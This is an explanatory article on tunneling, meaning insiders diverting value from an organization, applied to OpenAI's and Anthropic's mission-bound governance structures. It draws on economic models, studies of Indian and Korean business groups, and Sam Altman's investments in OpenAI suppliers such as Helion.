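# Tunneling risks in nonprofit-controlled and capped-profit AI labs

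## Tunneling, and how mission-bound AI labs are built

Tunneling is the transfer of value out of an organization to the people who control it, at the expense of others who have a claim on it. The term comes from the Czech Republic, where it described stripping companies of their assets at the expense of minority shareholders, as if through an underground tunnel. Economists and lawyers have since studied it mostly in ordinary companies, where controlling shareholders or managers take value from smaller shareholders.

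The same problem can arise at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and "mission-bound labs", meaning that they raise money from investors but have legal documents that commit them to a public purpose besides profit. An insider at such a lab (a director, officer, founder or large investor able to influence its decisions) could take value that belongs to the other investors, as at any company. An insider could also take money or power that the lab's documents reserve for the public purpose. The usual protections fit this second case less well because legislators and courts designed most of them for shareholders.

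### What the term covers

*Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) gives the definition that later writers have built on. It uses the word narrowly, for cases in which a controlling shareholder, usually also a top manager, transfers a company's resources to himself. He can do this through self-dealing, meaning transactions in which he has an interest on both sides. He might buy the company's assets cheaply, sell it goods at inflated prices, have it guarantee his loans, pay himself too much, or take a business opportunity that belonged to the company. He can also increase his share of the company without moving any assets, for instance by issuing new shares on terms that dilute the other shareholders, or by forcing small holders to sell out (a "freezeout").

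The definition includes theft and fraud, which are illegal everywhere, but Johnson and colleagues were more interested in conduct that courts had examined and allowed. One of their French cases involved the Peronnet family, which controlled a company called SARL Peronnet. An outside firm, SAICO, held a minority stake. The family set up a second company that it alone owned. The new company bought land, borrowed money to build a warehouse, leased the warehouse to SARL Peronnet and repaid the loan out of the rent. The family had acquired a building with money from a company that it only partly owned. SAICO sued, arguing that the opportunity to build the warehouse had belonged to SARL Peronnet.

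SAICO lost. The court noted that SARL Peronnet's sales had grown during the period and that SAICO had benefited. It concluded that the arrangement had a legitimate business purpose and that the family had not made it solely to enrich itself. The court did not consider whether the rent was fair.

Johnson and colleagues trace results like this one to the choice between two legal duties. The duty of care requires a director to act as a reasonable person would, and courts applying it usually give directors the benefit of the doubt (the "business judgment rule"). The duty of loyalty, which covers conflicts of interest, forbids insiders to profit at the expense of those they serve and lets a court ask whether the terms were fair. The French court in effect judged the Peronnets by the duty of care. Johnson and colleagues think an American or British court would have been very suspicious unless the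 family could show, through an independent valuation or the approval of independent directors, that the lease resembled a bargain between strangers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are organized in Delaware, so the stricter American approach governs them. The Peronnet reasoning still matters for a mission-bound lab, because a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity can plausibly justify almost any deal. For example, a lab could justify leasing computers from its chief executive's private company on the grounds that it needs computers. Johnson and colleagues add that shareholders are less likely to win a remedy where courts weigh the interests of creditors, employees and the wider community alongside theirs, and directors of a mission-bound company have to weigh similar interests. Their cases do not establish whether Delaware judges would be more lenient with a conflicted insider for this reason. It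 seems clear, though, that asking whether a deal served the mission is too weak a test, and that the price and terms need to be examined separately.

### Cash flow, assets, equity and control

*Law and tunneling*, by Atanasov, Bernard Black and Conrad Ciccotello, widens the definition to include transfers to managers who are not controlling shareholders. The wider definition suits AI labs better, since a chief executive can run one while owning little or none of it. The article then classifies tunneling by what the insider takes.

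Cash flow tunneling removes part of the current year's cash but leaves the organization's productive assets alone. It can recur every year, often through a firm that the insider controls. For example, in an Italian case discussed by Johnson and colleagues, minority owners of Marcilli, a machinery maker, alleged that its Swiss parent made it export only through the parent, which then added too large a markup. The court declined to appoint an investigator.

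Asset tunneling moves major long-term assets out of the organization for less than their market value, or into it for more. The assets may be intangible, such as an AI lab's models and research. The damage lasts because the organization loses some of its future earning capacity, and its remaining assets may be worth less without the ones it lost.

Equity tunneling changes who owns the organization but leaves its assets and cash in place. Volkswagen, which held 75% of the carmaker Audi, bought out a small shareholder at 145 marks a share, relying on a valuation that Volkswagen had provided. Two weeks later it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a much larger stake. Johnson and colleagues report that Germany's Supreme Court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint on the ground that a controlling shareholder owed him no duty of loyalty.

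Atanasov and his co-authors compare the firm to a grove of apple trees. Cash flow tunneling is like stealing some of this year's apples, asset tunneling is like stealing trees, and equity tunneling is like stealing claims to ownership of the grove. Cash flow tunneling affects the income statement and asset tunneling affects the balance sheet, but equity tunneling often does not appear in the financial statements. They conclude that American law stops some "brute-force schemes" but often lets more complex ones through. That conclusion is about public companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic both grew as private companies, about which outsiders learn much less.

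In an organization that exists for a purpose, diverting control is also a kind of tunneling. Insiders gain the power to choose directors or set policy, and the body responsible for the mission loses it, even if no money changes hands. An investor who cares only about returns might accept a good price for his votes and consider himself no worse off, but for a charity whose purpose depends on steering a company, no price may be enough. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, made this point to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2024, when OpenAI was planning to release its business from its nonprofit parent's control. "It's not a numerical amount," she said of what the nonprofit would be giving up. "It's a position that is rare." She said that a nonprofit left with grants to give out, however large, would no longer be able to guide the work from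 the inside.

A shift of control, the fourth category, is tunneling only if the people who gain control do so at the expense of those the mission is meant to serve. That is harder to establish than the underpricing of a share, because founders may seek extra votes to protect a mission from impatient investors, and a board may give up powers it never used.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation at OpenAI

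OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. An American nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money and even own a business, but it may not distribute the surplus to private individuals, and its directors must pursue its stated purpose. In Chan Loui's example of the usual arrangement, a charity runs a spaghetti factory. The factory pays tax, and its net income goes directly to the charity for charitable use. In its founding certificate in Delaware, OpenAI gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and promised that the results would benefit the public. In its California registration, it described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

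By 2019 OpenAI had raised only about $130 million of the $1 billion it sought in donations, and it created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. In this capped-profit company, investors' and employees' returns were limited to a set multiple of what they had put in (as much as 100 times, in Chan Loui's account), and any further profit went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the whole structure. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". There were two safeguards besides the cap. A majority of the nonprofit's directors had to be independent, which OpenAI defined as holding no equity in it. Investors would also have no rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system smarter than humans, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built one.

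In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* on October 28, 2025 that the company had completed a recapitalization and that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control. Ordinary shares replaced the capped interests, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

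A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. This duty is weaker than a charity's. Chan Loui called the PBC's goal of doing good "aspirational" and contrasted it with the binding duties that tax-exemption and nonprofit law impose. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC more strongly, as "required to advance its stated mission" and to consider all stakeholders. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile given that mainly stockholders can enforce this requirement. The Foundation's position above the company is therefore important. It appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the original proposal, reports that decisions on safety and security also need the Foundation's approval, and that the Foundation can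 stop the company from releasing a model.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which did not start from a charity, is a Delaware PBC. Its charter gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company's main innovation was to add a trust to this form.

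By its own account, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a stockholder because the public benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. The rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders". The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. They have no financial interest in the company, but they elect a majority of its directors through a special class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, keeps that power in place. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that shortly before the filing the trust's share of the board was four of seven seats, one of them vacant. The post also notes that the trust agreement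 is not public, so outsiders cannot check the terms on which someone might amend or dissolve the trust.

| Structure | Who chooses the directors | Who receives the profits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015: nonprofit | The nonprofit's own board | Nobody privately; any surplus serves the purpose |
| OpenAI, 2019: capped-profit company under the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board governs the company | Investors and employees up to the cap, then the nonprofit |
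| OpenAI, since October 2025: PBC under the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | All stockholders in proportion; the Foundation held 26% at the outset |
| Anthropic: PBC with the LTBT | The trust elects a majority and other stockholders elect the rest | Holders of ordinary shares; the trust receives nothing |

### Who would bear the loss

In the cases that Johnson and colleagues describe, a large shareholder controls the company and a small one is the victim. At the labs, by contrast, the body with formal control is among those with the most to lose. The OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's directors, and the LTBT chooses most of Anthropic's. An insider who wanted to tunnel would have to get around these bodies or gain influence over the people who run them.

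At OpenAI, the charity is the most obvious potential victim. It owns shares, so it can lose money in any of the ways an ordinary shareholder can, and it can also lose control. It is vulnerable because it has no owners to complain when its directors bargain badly. Wiblin and Chan Loui described the nonprofit of 2024 as a group of part-time board members, with about $19 million in assets on its 2022 accounts, overseeing a business valued at $156 billion. Sam Altman, the chief executive of the business, sat on the nonprofit's board. Wiblin also noted that every dollar the charity failed to obtain in the restructuring would stay with investors and staff. None of this shows that anyone cheated the charity. OpenAI replies that the board had independent financial advisers on the 2025 terms, that the directors approved them unanimously, and that the attorneys general of California and Delaware discussed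 the plan with the company for nearly a year.

The charity and Anthropic's trust are both meant to serve the public, whose claim is the largest and the hardest to enforce. The public as such holds no shares, so it cannot vote, or sell when it loses confidence. It also cannot protect itself in advance, as investors can by paying less for shares in a company whose controller they distrust. State attorneys general represent the public's interest in a charity's assets, but Anthropic is not a charity, so the public depends on the trustees there.

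Employees can both lose and gain from tunneling. Wiblin argued that many of OpenAI's scientists joined because of the nonprofit structure and would have worked elsewhere had it been an ordinary company. If so, they gave their work in exchange for a promise, and they lose if it is broken. Many also own equity, so they gain when value moves from the charity to the stockholders. Donors are in a simpler position because they gave money for a purpose and received no shares. The best known of them, Elon Musk, sued over OpenAI's shift from its original form, and a jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

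Outside investors are the closest match to the minority shareholders in classic tunneling cases. They own stock, can enforce directors' duties, and will be able to sell more easily if the labs list their shares. Anthropic has applied to do so, and OpenAI submitted a confidential draft filing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). But investors differ greatly in power. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group after the recapitalization, slightly more than the Foundation did. An investor that large may act as an insider in some transactions and still be harmed by others.

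### Pay, bad bargains and mission drift

Proving tunneling requires showing that an insider gained, that someone with a claim on the organization lost, and that the terms were worse than an unconnected party would have accepted. A related-party transaction, meaning a deal between the organization and an insider or an insider's company, shows that the insider had an opportunity to tunnel but does not by itself prove all three. In some of these deals, the insider instead supports the organization on generous terms, which Atanasov and his co-authors call "propping".

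High pay is the most common source of confusion about tunneling. Atanasov and his co-authors count a manager's pay as tunneling only to the extent that it exceeds the market rate. By that test, a researcher who accepts an enormous sum from one lab is not tunneling if several others would offer the same. The test is harder to apply to a founder or chief executive, because there are few comparable jobs and the pay may depend on directors he helped choose.

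Johnson and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes from the definition, including incompetent management and investing too much or too little. If a lab overpays an unrelated supplier for a data center, its stockholders and its mission suffer, but no insider profits. The business judgment rule exists largely to protect directors who make such mistakes. The same contract would need a different inquiry if a director owned shares in the supplier.

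Mission drift can do great harm to a lab's purpose without enriching anyone. OpenAI has reworded its mission over the years, and Fortune (2026) quotes the critic Ebrahim as saying that because neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". OpenAI says the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal", and it still uses the language of safety when it discusses the mission. Even if Ebrahim is right, the change is tunneling only if an insider profits from it. But a loosely worded mission gives the charity or an attorney general less to rely on if an insider does later profit at the charity's expense.

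## Why the gap between control and ownership invites diversion

A company's sole owner gains nothing by moving a dollar from its bank account to his own, but someone who runs the company and owns none of it gains the full dollar. Most insiders fall between these extremes. Economists describe their position by comparing control rights, which are the power to choose directors or decide what the organization does, with cash-flow rights, which are the share of its profits or value that a person can claim. They call the gap between the two the "wedge".

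A wedge between control and ownership can arise from shares with extra votes, or from a "pyramid", in which one company controls another. If a family owns 51% of one company, and that company owns 51% of a second, the family controls both but can claim only about 26% of the second company's profits. Mission-bound labs create a wedge deliberately by giving formal control to people with little or no personal claim on the profits, in the hope that those people will put the mission first.

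### A simple model of diversion

Suppose that a controller can claim a share *a* of a company's profit *P*, and that he diverts a fraction *s* of the profit to himself before the company shares out the rest. Diversion is costly because he has to disguise it and risks a lawsuit. The standard model sets this cost at (k/2)s²P, where *k* stands for the strength of legal protection. Because *s* is squared, small diversions are cheap and each further dollar is harder to take than the one before. The controller's total payoff is:

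a(1 − s)P + sP − (k/2)s²P

This adds his share of the profit left in the company to the amount he diverts, and then subtracts the cost. An extra dollar diverted brings him one dollar, but it reduces his own share of the profit by *a* dollars and adds *ks* dollars of cost. He stops when 1 = a + ks, so the fraction that maximizes his payoff is:

s = (1 − a)/k

The formula holds when *k* is at least 1 − a. If protection is weaker, he takes everything. The table applies the formula to a company with a profit of $100 million, using illustrative values of *k*.

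| Controller's share (a) | Legal protection (k) | Amount diverted | Controller's net gain | Loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $20.0 million | $10.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 0.26 | 5 | $14.8 million | $5.5 million | $11.0 million |
| 0 | 10 | $10.0 million | $5.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 0.26 | 10 | $7.4 million | $2.7 million | $5.5 million |

At a given level of legal protection, a controller with no equity diverts the most, because none of the money he takes would otherwise have come to him. A 26% stake reduces diversion by 26%, and doubling legal protection halves it. The controller gains only half of what the others lose, because the cost of diversion uses up the rest.

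The OpenAI Foundation started with a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, but those shares belong to the charity, so a director with no shares of his own has an *a* of zero, not the value in the second row of the table. The same is true of Anthropic's trustees, and of an executive such as Sam Altman, who holds no direct equity in OpenAI. Having no financial interest removes one reason to favor investors over the mission, but in the model it also removes a reason to protect the company's money.

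*Propping and Tunnelling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003) uses a related model that may suit young companies better. In it, an entrepreneur steals from the company's retained funds before they are invested, so the company need not be making a profit that year. An entrepreneur who owns part of the company steals less when the investment would earn a higher return, because he will share in the proceeds, but if he has no stake, the return has no effect on how much he steals.

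### What the model leaves out

The model describes a financial incentive, and an executive with the largest incentive may still take nothing. It leaves out reputation, except insofar as *k* includes the risk of exposure. The head of a leading AI lab depends on the confidence of investors, staff and governments, and could lose far more from a scandal than he would gain from an overpriced contract.

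It also leaves out future pay. An executive who owns no shares today may expect the board to grant him some later, which would give him a reason to protect the company's value now.

Belief in the mission could restrain a controller as much as equity does. If he feels each dollar the mission loses as a loss of *m* dollars to himself, the formula becomes s = (1 − a − m)/k. People do act on such beliefs, as OpenAI's early donors did. But a founder who thinks his other company also benefits humanity may feel that moving money there takes nothing from the mission, in which case *m* is close to zero.

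### What happens when an investor reaches a profit cap

The model can be extended to a capped-profit company, such as OpenAI's business before the recapitalization. The following argument is derived from the model and is not a finding about any actual investor.

Suppose an investor can claim 26% of a lab's profit until the investor reaches its cap, and also sells the lab supplies at a price it can influence. While the cap is a long way off, the investor is like the 26% owner in the table. Once it reaches the cap, it gains nothing from another dollar left in the company, so its *a* falls to zero, but it still gains the full value of any dollar it receives through the supply contract. With *k* at 5 and a profit of $100 million, the amount it diverts rises from $14.8 million to $20 million.

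The incentive changes shortly before the investor reaches the cap. If it has $20.8 million or less still to collect, it can divert the full $20 million, because 26% of the remaining $80 million would still take it to the cap. If it has more than about $22.2 million to collect, the cap doesn't affect that year's choice. But this calculation treats each year separately. An investor confident of eventually reaching the cap might have the stronger incentive much earlier, since a dollar missing from this year's profit would only delay its return.

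Once every investor has reached its cap, the nonprofit bears the whole loss from any diversion. A cap therefore protects the nonprofit only if someone checks the prices that capped investors charge the company, or if the cap's terms count a supplier's excess profit as part of the investor's return. OpenAI's recapitalization removed this particular incentive to divert money, because ordinary shares have no cap.

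### Evidence from Indian business groups

This is hard to test directly because insiders try to hide what they take. *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, 2002) infers tunneling from reported profits instead. Consider a family that controls two companies but has a large stake in only one. If good luck in its industry would normally raise the low-stake company's profit by 100 rupees, the family has a reason to move some of that money to the high-stake company. If it does, the low-stake company will report a gain of less than 100 rupees, and the high-stake company's profit will rise even though nothing has changed in its own industry. When the high-stake company has the good luck, the extra profit should stay there.

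This asymmetry helps rule out other explanations. Bad management could explain why one company loses money, but not why another gains it. Companies in a group might insure each other against bad years, but then money should flow in both directions.

Bertrand and colleagues used about 18,600 annual observations of Indian companies from 1989 to 1999. To measure luck, they predicted each company's profit by applying the average return on assets of the other companies in its industry to its own assets. For each extra rupee of predicted profit, companies outside business groups earned about 1.05 rupees and group companies about 0.75. As a stand-in for the family's stake, they used the percentage of shares that directors held. Each additional percentage point raised what a group company earned per extra predicted rupee by about 0.03 rupee. The gap in director ownership between the top and bottom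 companies of a group averaged 15 points, which corresponds to a difference of 0.45 rupee per extra predicted rupee.

They estimated that about 61% of the missing money reappeared elsewhere in the group. The money came from companies in which directors held relatively few shares, but the evidence on where it went is weaker. The company with the highest director ownership seemed to gain the most, but the difference was not statistically significant.

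Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, dispute these findings. They point out that the database then omitted companies that later failed, and that many companies had not disclosed their owners. They also object that the original study treated each company's annual results as independent, although results in one year are related to those in the next. Using a larger dataset that ran to 2008, they first reproduced a shortfall of 0.289 rupee for group companies, with a standard error of 0.015. Correcting for the relation between years left the shortfall almost unchanged at 0.295 but raised the standard error to 0.295 as well, so the estimate is compatible with a great deal of tunneling or with none.

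Siegel and Choudhury also offer an innocent explanation. Group companies tend to do more manufacturing, while independent ones more often resell finished goods. A manufacturer has to spend more on energy, repairs and marketing when demand rises, so it keeps less of the gain. They illustrate this with two coal companies in West Bengal. In 2004 the independent company had a profit margin of 47% and the group company had one of 4%. That difference could come from their operations rather than from tunneling, since the group company made a wider range of products and spent about 7% of its sales on power and fuel, while its rival spent almost nothing.

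This example is less persuasive than it appears, because energy accounts for only about seven of the 43 percentage points between the two margins. Energy is also a poor explanation for the original result, since Bertrand and colleagues found no evidence of tunneling in operating profit, which they defined as sales minus raw materials, energy and wages. The shortfall appeared in nonoperating profit, which covers everything else, such as bad-debt write-offs and one-off gains and losses. Repairs and advertising would also count as nonoperating items, so they could explain part of the shortfall. Siegel and Choudhury concede that groups might be hiding tunneling in their operating costs, but consider this less likely than the simpler explanation.

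The Indian evidence suggests tunneling but does not settle how common it was. The link between tunneling and ownership, which matters most for the model, is also in doubt. Siegel and Choudhury found no robust relationship when they retested it, although they had only 1,717 observations of group companies and little confidence in the ownership data. The method remains useful if the companies being compared have similar costs, but this condition would be hard to meet for AI labs because they have few close peers.

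### Evidence from Korean acquisitions

*Tunneling or Value Added?* (Bae, Kang and Kim, 2002) examined acquisitions by companies in Korea's family-controlled business groups, or chaebols. On average, the acquiring company's share price fell, so its minority shareholders lost money. The controlling shareholder nevertheless tended to benefit, because the acquisition raised the value of other companies in the group.

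Suppose, for example, that a family owns 10% of the acquirer and 40% of a struggling affiliate. The acquisition costs the acquirer's shareholders $100 million and benefits the affiliate's shareholders by $50 million. The family loses $10 million on the acquirer and gains $20 million on the affiliate, so it gains $10 million overall even though the two companies together are worth $50 million less. An executive who had no stake in a lab but a large stake in its acquisition target would have an even stronger reason to approve such a deal.

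Almeida, Park and colleagues suggest that companies low in a chaebol's pyramid may perform badly because families put less profitable businesses there, not because anyone has tunneled money out of them. This is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of profitability. It is less of a problem for Bae and colleagues, who looked at how share prices changed when a company made an acquisition.

Other Korean research is more favorable to the tunneling explanation. Cho and Lim (2018), in *Tunneling by Related-party Transactions*, found a relationship between controlling shareholders' earnings and their cash-flow rights that indicated transfers between affiliates. *Why Does Corporate Governance Affect Firm Value*, which covers 1998 to 2004, used a test similar to the Indian one and found that better-governed companies' profits followed those of their industry more closely, as one would expect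 if insiders were diverting less.

### What buyers pay for control

Another approach is to ask what control is worth to the people who buy it. "Private benefits of control" are the benefits a controller does not share with other shareholders in proportion to their holdings. They include tunneled money, but also perks, useful business information and the satisfaction of being in charge.

Researchers can estimate these benefits when someone sells a controlling block of shares. If a buyer pays $15 a share for 30% of a company and the shares then trade at $10, the buyer has paid a $5 premium on 30% of the shares, which equals 15% of the company's market value. The buyer presumably expects to recover that premium in ways that other shareholders cannot.

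Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied this method to 393 sales in 39 countries. Control was worth 14% of a company's equity value on average, ranging from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The value can be negative because control can be a burden, for instance when a failing company damages its owner's reputation.

The working-paper version, *Private Benefits of Control* (2002), compares these premiums with national institutions. Premiums were lower where the law protected minority shareholders and courts enforced it, as the model implies for a higher *k*. They were also lower where more people read newspapers and companies complied with tax law, and these two factors seemed to matter most when Dyck and Zingales tested all of them together. They argue that the press can shame insiders, and that tax inspectors, like minority shareholders, want to verify a company's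 income. They caution that countries with good courts tend to have good newspapers too, which makes the effects hard to separate.

These estimates are rough. Dyck and Zingales put the value of control at 65% in Brazil and 2% in Australia, but another researcher, who used the prices of shares with different voting rights, found 23% in both countries. The figures may also be out of date, since Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that private benefits had fallen significantly over time, although investor protection still mattered.

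The 14% premium reflects what a buyer expects to gain, and not all of that comes at other people's expense, so it is not an estimate of what insiders could extract from a lab. For example, Dyck and Zingales note that an executive may profit from an opportunity that the company could not have used. They also explain that the harmful part is hard to stop because experts can honestly disagree about a fair price, so courts may be unable to detect a small deviation, even when it is worth a lot because the volume of trade is large. Overcharging by 2% on a $10 billion computing contract would transfer $200 million. However, the press follows the leading labs closely, which may restrain their insiders more than it would at an obscure company.

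### Why controllers sometimes put money in

Controllers also rescue their companies. In 1999 Lee Kun Hee, head of the family that controls Samsung, gave some of his personal wealth to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, which was close to bankruptcy. Friedman and colleagues call this "propping" and treat it as tunneling in reverse.

In one model, a controller props up a company so that it survives and he can collect his share of future profits and still steal from it later. Debt makes this choice more pressing because a missed payment ends the company. After a moderate setback, he steals less or even contributes his own money. After a severe one, he concludes that the company is beyond saving and takes as much as he can.

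Friedman and colleagues looked for signs of propping in five countries during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Share prices fell further at companies with more debt, but this effect was about half as large at companies in pyramids. They infer that investors expected controllers to support those companies. The evidence is only just statistically significant. It is also indirect, because they could not observe the transfers and had to assume that structures that make it easy to take money out also make it easy to put money in.

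Past generosity may be weak evidence of how an insider will behave later. An investor who gives a struggling lab cheap computing power may sincerely support its mission, or may be protecting an opportunity to charge more once the lab depends on it. Both motives can lead to the same behavior until the lab has money worth taking.

### The importance of other businesses

*The Agency Costs of Controlling Shareholders*, a 2017 working draft by Bebchuk and Hamdani, argues that economists and courts have focused too much on the gap between control and ownership, and that a controller's other businesses are also an important source of risk because they give him both a motive to divert value and somewhere to send it. In the simple model, an executive with no equity in a lab has a large incentive to divert value, but if he has no outside interests, he has few ways to do so beyond excessive pay or outright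 theft. An executive who owns several technology companies has many more ways to divert value.

To divert value from a lab, a chief executive may not need a contract between the lab and a company he owns. For example, a lab might choose a cloud provider on ordinary terms, and the provider might separately give a discount to the chief executive's private company. Because the lab has dealt only with an outsider, rules on related-party transactions might not apply. Bebchuk and Hamdani call this "indirect tunneling" and think that lawmakers could not eliminate it without unduly intrusive and costly rules. Anyone assessing a lab therefore needs to know what else its leaders own, as well as how much of the lab they own.

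## Contracts with companies that a lab's leaders own

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed a federal court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested (Reuters, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies*, 2026). Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, but he testified that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). OpenAI's dealings with these nine companies may therefore affect his wealth more than OpenAI's own profits do.

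### Gains from price and gains from valuation

Suppose an insider at a lab owns 30% of a supplier. If the lab pays the supplier $10 million more than a fair price, the insider's shares become worth about $3 million more. An auditor might discover the overpayment by comparing the price with what other suppliers charge.

The insider can also gain when the lab pays a fair price. A young company that signs a famous customer can more easily raise money and attract other customers. If investors value the supplier at $2 billion because of the contract, the insider gains $300 million on paper, which is 100 times what he would make from the overcharge. Checking only the contract price would not reveal this gain.

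This larger gain is tunneling only if someone with a claim on the lab also loses. The lab might lose by choosing a worse supplier than it otherwise would have, or by signing a contract it did not need. It might also give its endorsement away for nothing, when a negotiator with no stake in the supplier would have asked for shares in return. If none of this happened, the insider profited from a conflict of interest but took nothing from the lab. A reviewer would have to ask whether the lab would have signed the contract on the same terms if the insider had no stake in the supplier.

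### What Altman owned

The court document gave the fair market value of Altman's holdings on December 31, 2025.

| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-aging drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold by the end of 2025; worth over $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024 |
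| Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio | Personnel software, AI devices, AI software and AI drug development | Reuters gives no values |

Helion accounts for about two-thirds of the total, and Stripe and Retro for most of the rest. Altman made some of his investments before he ran OpenAI and others while running it. Fortune (2024) reports that he led a $500 million funding round for Helion in 2021 and put $180 million into Retro. The list shows that he had opportunities to benefit from OpenAI's contracts, but not that OpenAI got a bad deal from any of them.

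### Helion's power agreements

Altman testified that he was friends with Helion's founders and first invested in the company in 2015. According to GeekWire, he became its chairman that year and personally supplied $375 million of its 2021 funding round. Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue, so its valuation depends on what investors expect of it. A commitment from a large customer could change those expectations considerably.

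Altman said he proposed to OpenAI's board in late 2022 that it explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement on future energy supplies in 2024. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. A June 2024 Wall Street Journal article, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*, also reported that he had withdrawn from the talks.

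When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what this recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". The recusal evidently did not cover the choice of Helion as a possible partner or his recommendation of it. Altman also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power, and doing so while he chaired Helion's board. A chief executive in that position can influence which energy suppliers a lab considers long before anyone drafts a contract. Neither Reuters nor GeekWire reports who negotiated the terms for OpenAI.

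OpenAI has never bought electricity from Helion, so there is no sign that it has overpaid. Altman described the 2024 agreement as giving OpenAI the opportunity to buy electricity later. He knew of another agreement, in March 2026, but said he was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month, and a Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he left to let the companies explore future partnerships. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended Altman in court as "transparent" and said that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions. Leaving the board ended Altman's formal duties to Helion, but he kept his shares and so still had a financial interest in the outcome.

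### The proposal to invest in Helion

Altman also wanted OpenAI to buy a stake in Helion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted in a letter to him. OpenAI would have put about $500 million into a funding round of about $1 billion, at a valuation of around $35 billion (Business Today, 2026). Investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion in January 2025. The letter also quotes a report that the idea "unnerved" some OpenAI employees, who stayed out of an internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their comments could end up in court.

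Altman's stake in Helion was worth about $1.65 billion at a valuation of $5.4 billion, which implies that he owned about 31% of the company. He agreed in court that he owned roughly a third. The table shows what a 31% stake would be worth at three valuations, ignoring dilution from new shares.

| Helion's valuation | Value of a 31% stake | Gain since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (January 2025 round) | $1.7 billion | – |
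| $15.5 billion (June 2026 round) | $4.8 billion | $3.1 billion |
| $35 billion (reported proposal) | $10.9 billion | $9.2 billion |

The proposal would have given Altman a paper gain of about $9.2 billion from a $500 million investment by OpenAI, because a funding round prices every share in a company, including those that nobody is selling. At a $35 billion valuation, OpenAI would have bought about 1.4% of Helion, and the price it paid would have set the paper value of Altman's 31%.

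OpenAI's possible loss was much smaller. If Helion was really worth $15.5 billion, OpenAI would have received shares worth about $221 million for its $500 million and lost about $279 million. Most of Altman's gain would therefore not have come from OpenAI. That gain would have lasted only if later investors accepted the higher valuation, and if he had sold them shares at an inflated price, they would have borne the loss. He could also have benefited without selling, because a higher valuation makes it easier to borrow against shares.

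OpenAI does not seem to have made the investment. Longport's *As OpenAI Plans IPO, Altman Reported to Push Company Investment*, which summarizes the Journal's reporting, describes the proposal as rejected. In June 2026, Helion raised $465 million at the $15.5 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive Capital. *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026) does not name OpenAI among the investors. The round later grew to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026).

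The June valuation gives some support to Altman's view that Helion was worth more than its January 2025 valuation. Investors accepted a valuation nearly three times as high without OpenAI's participation. But it was still less than half the valuation at which he reportedly wanted OpenAI to invest. The prospect of business with OpenAI may also have raised the June valuation, because the two companies had by then begun to explore working together "at significant scale".

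Helion's prospects remain hard to judge, so a board could probably find an honest expert to defend almost any valuation within a wide range. Longport reports that the company missed its target of producing net power in 2024, and *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) found it hedging on its timeline again in September 2026. In October, however, the US government was planning to invest $175 million in Helion, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026).

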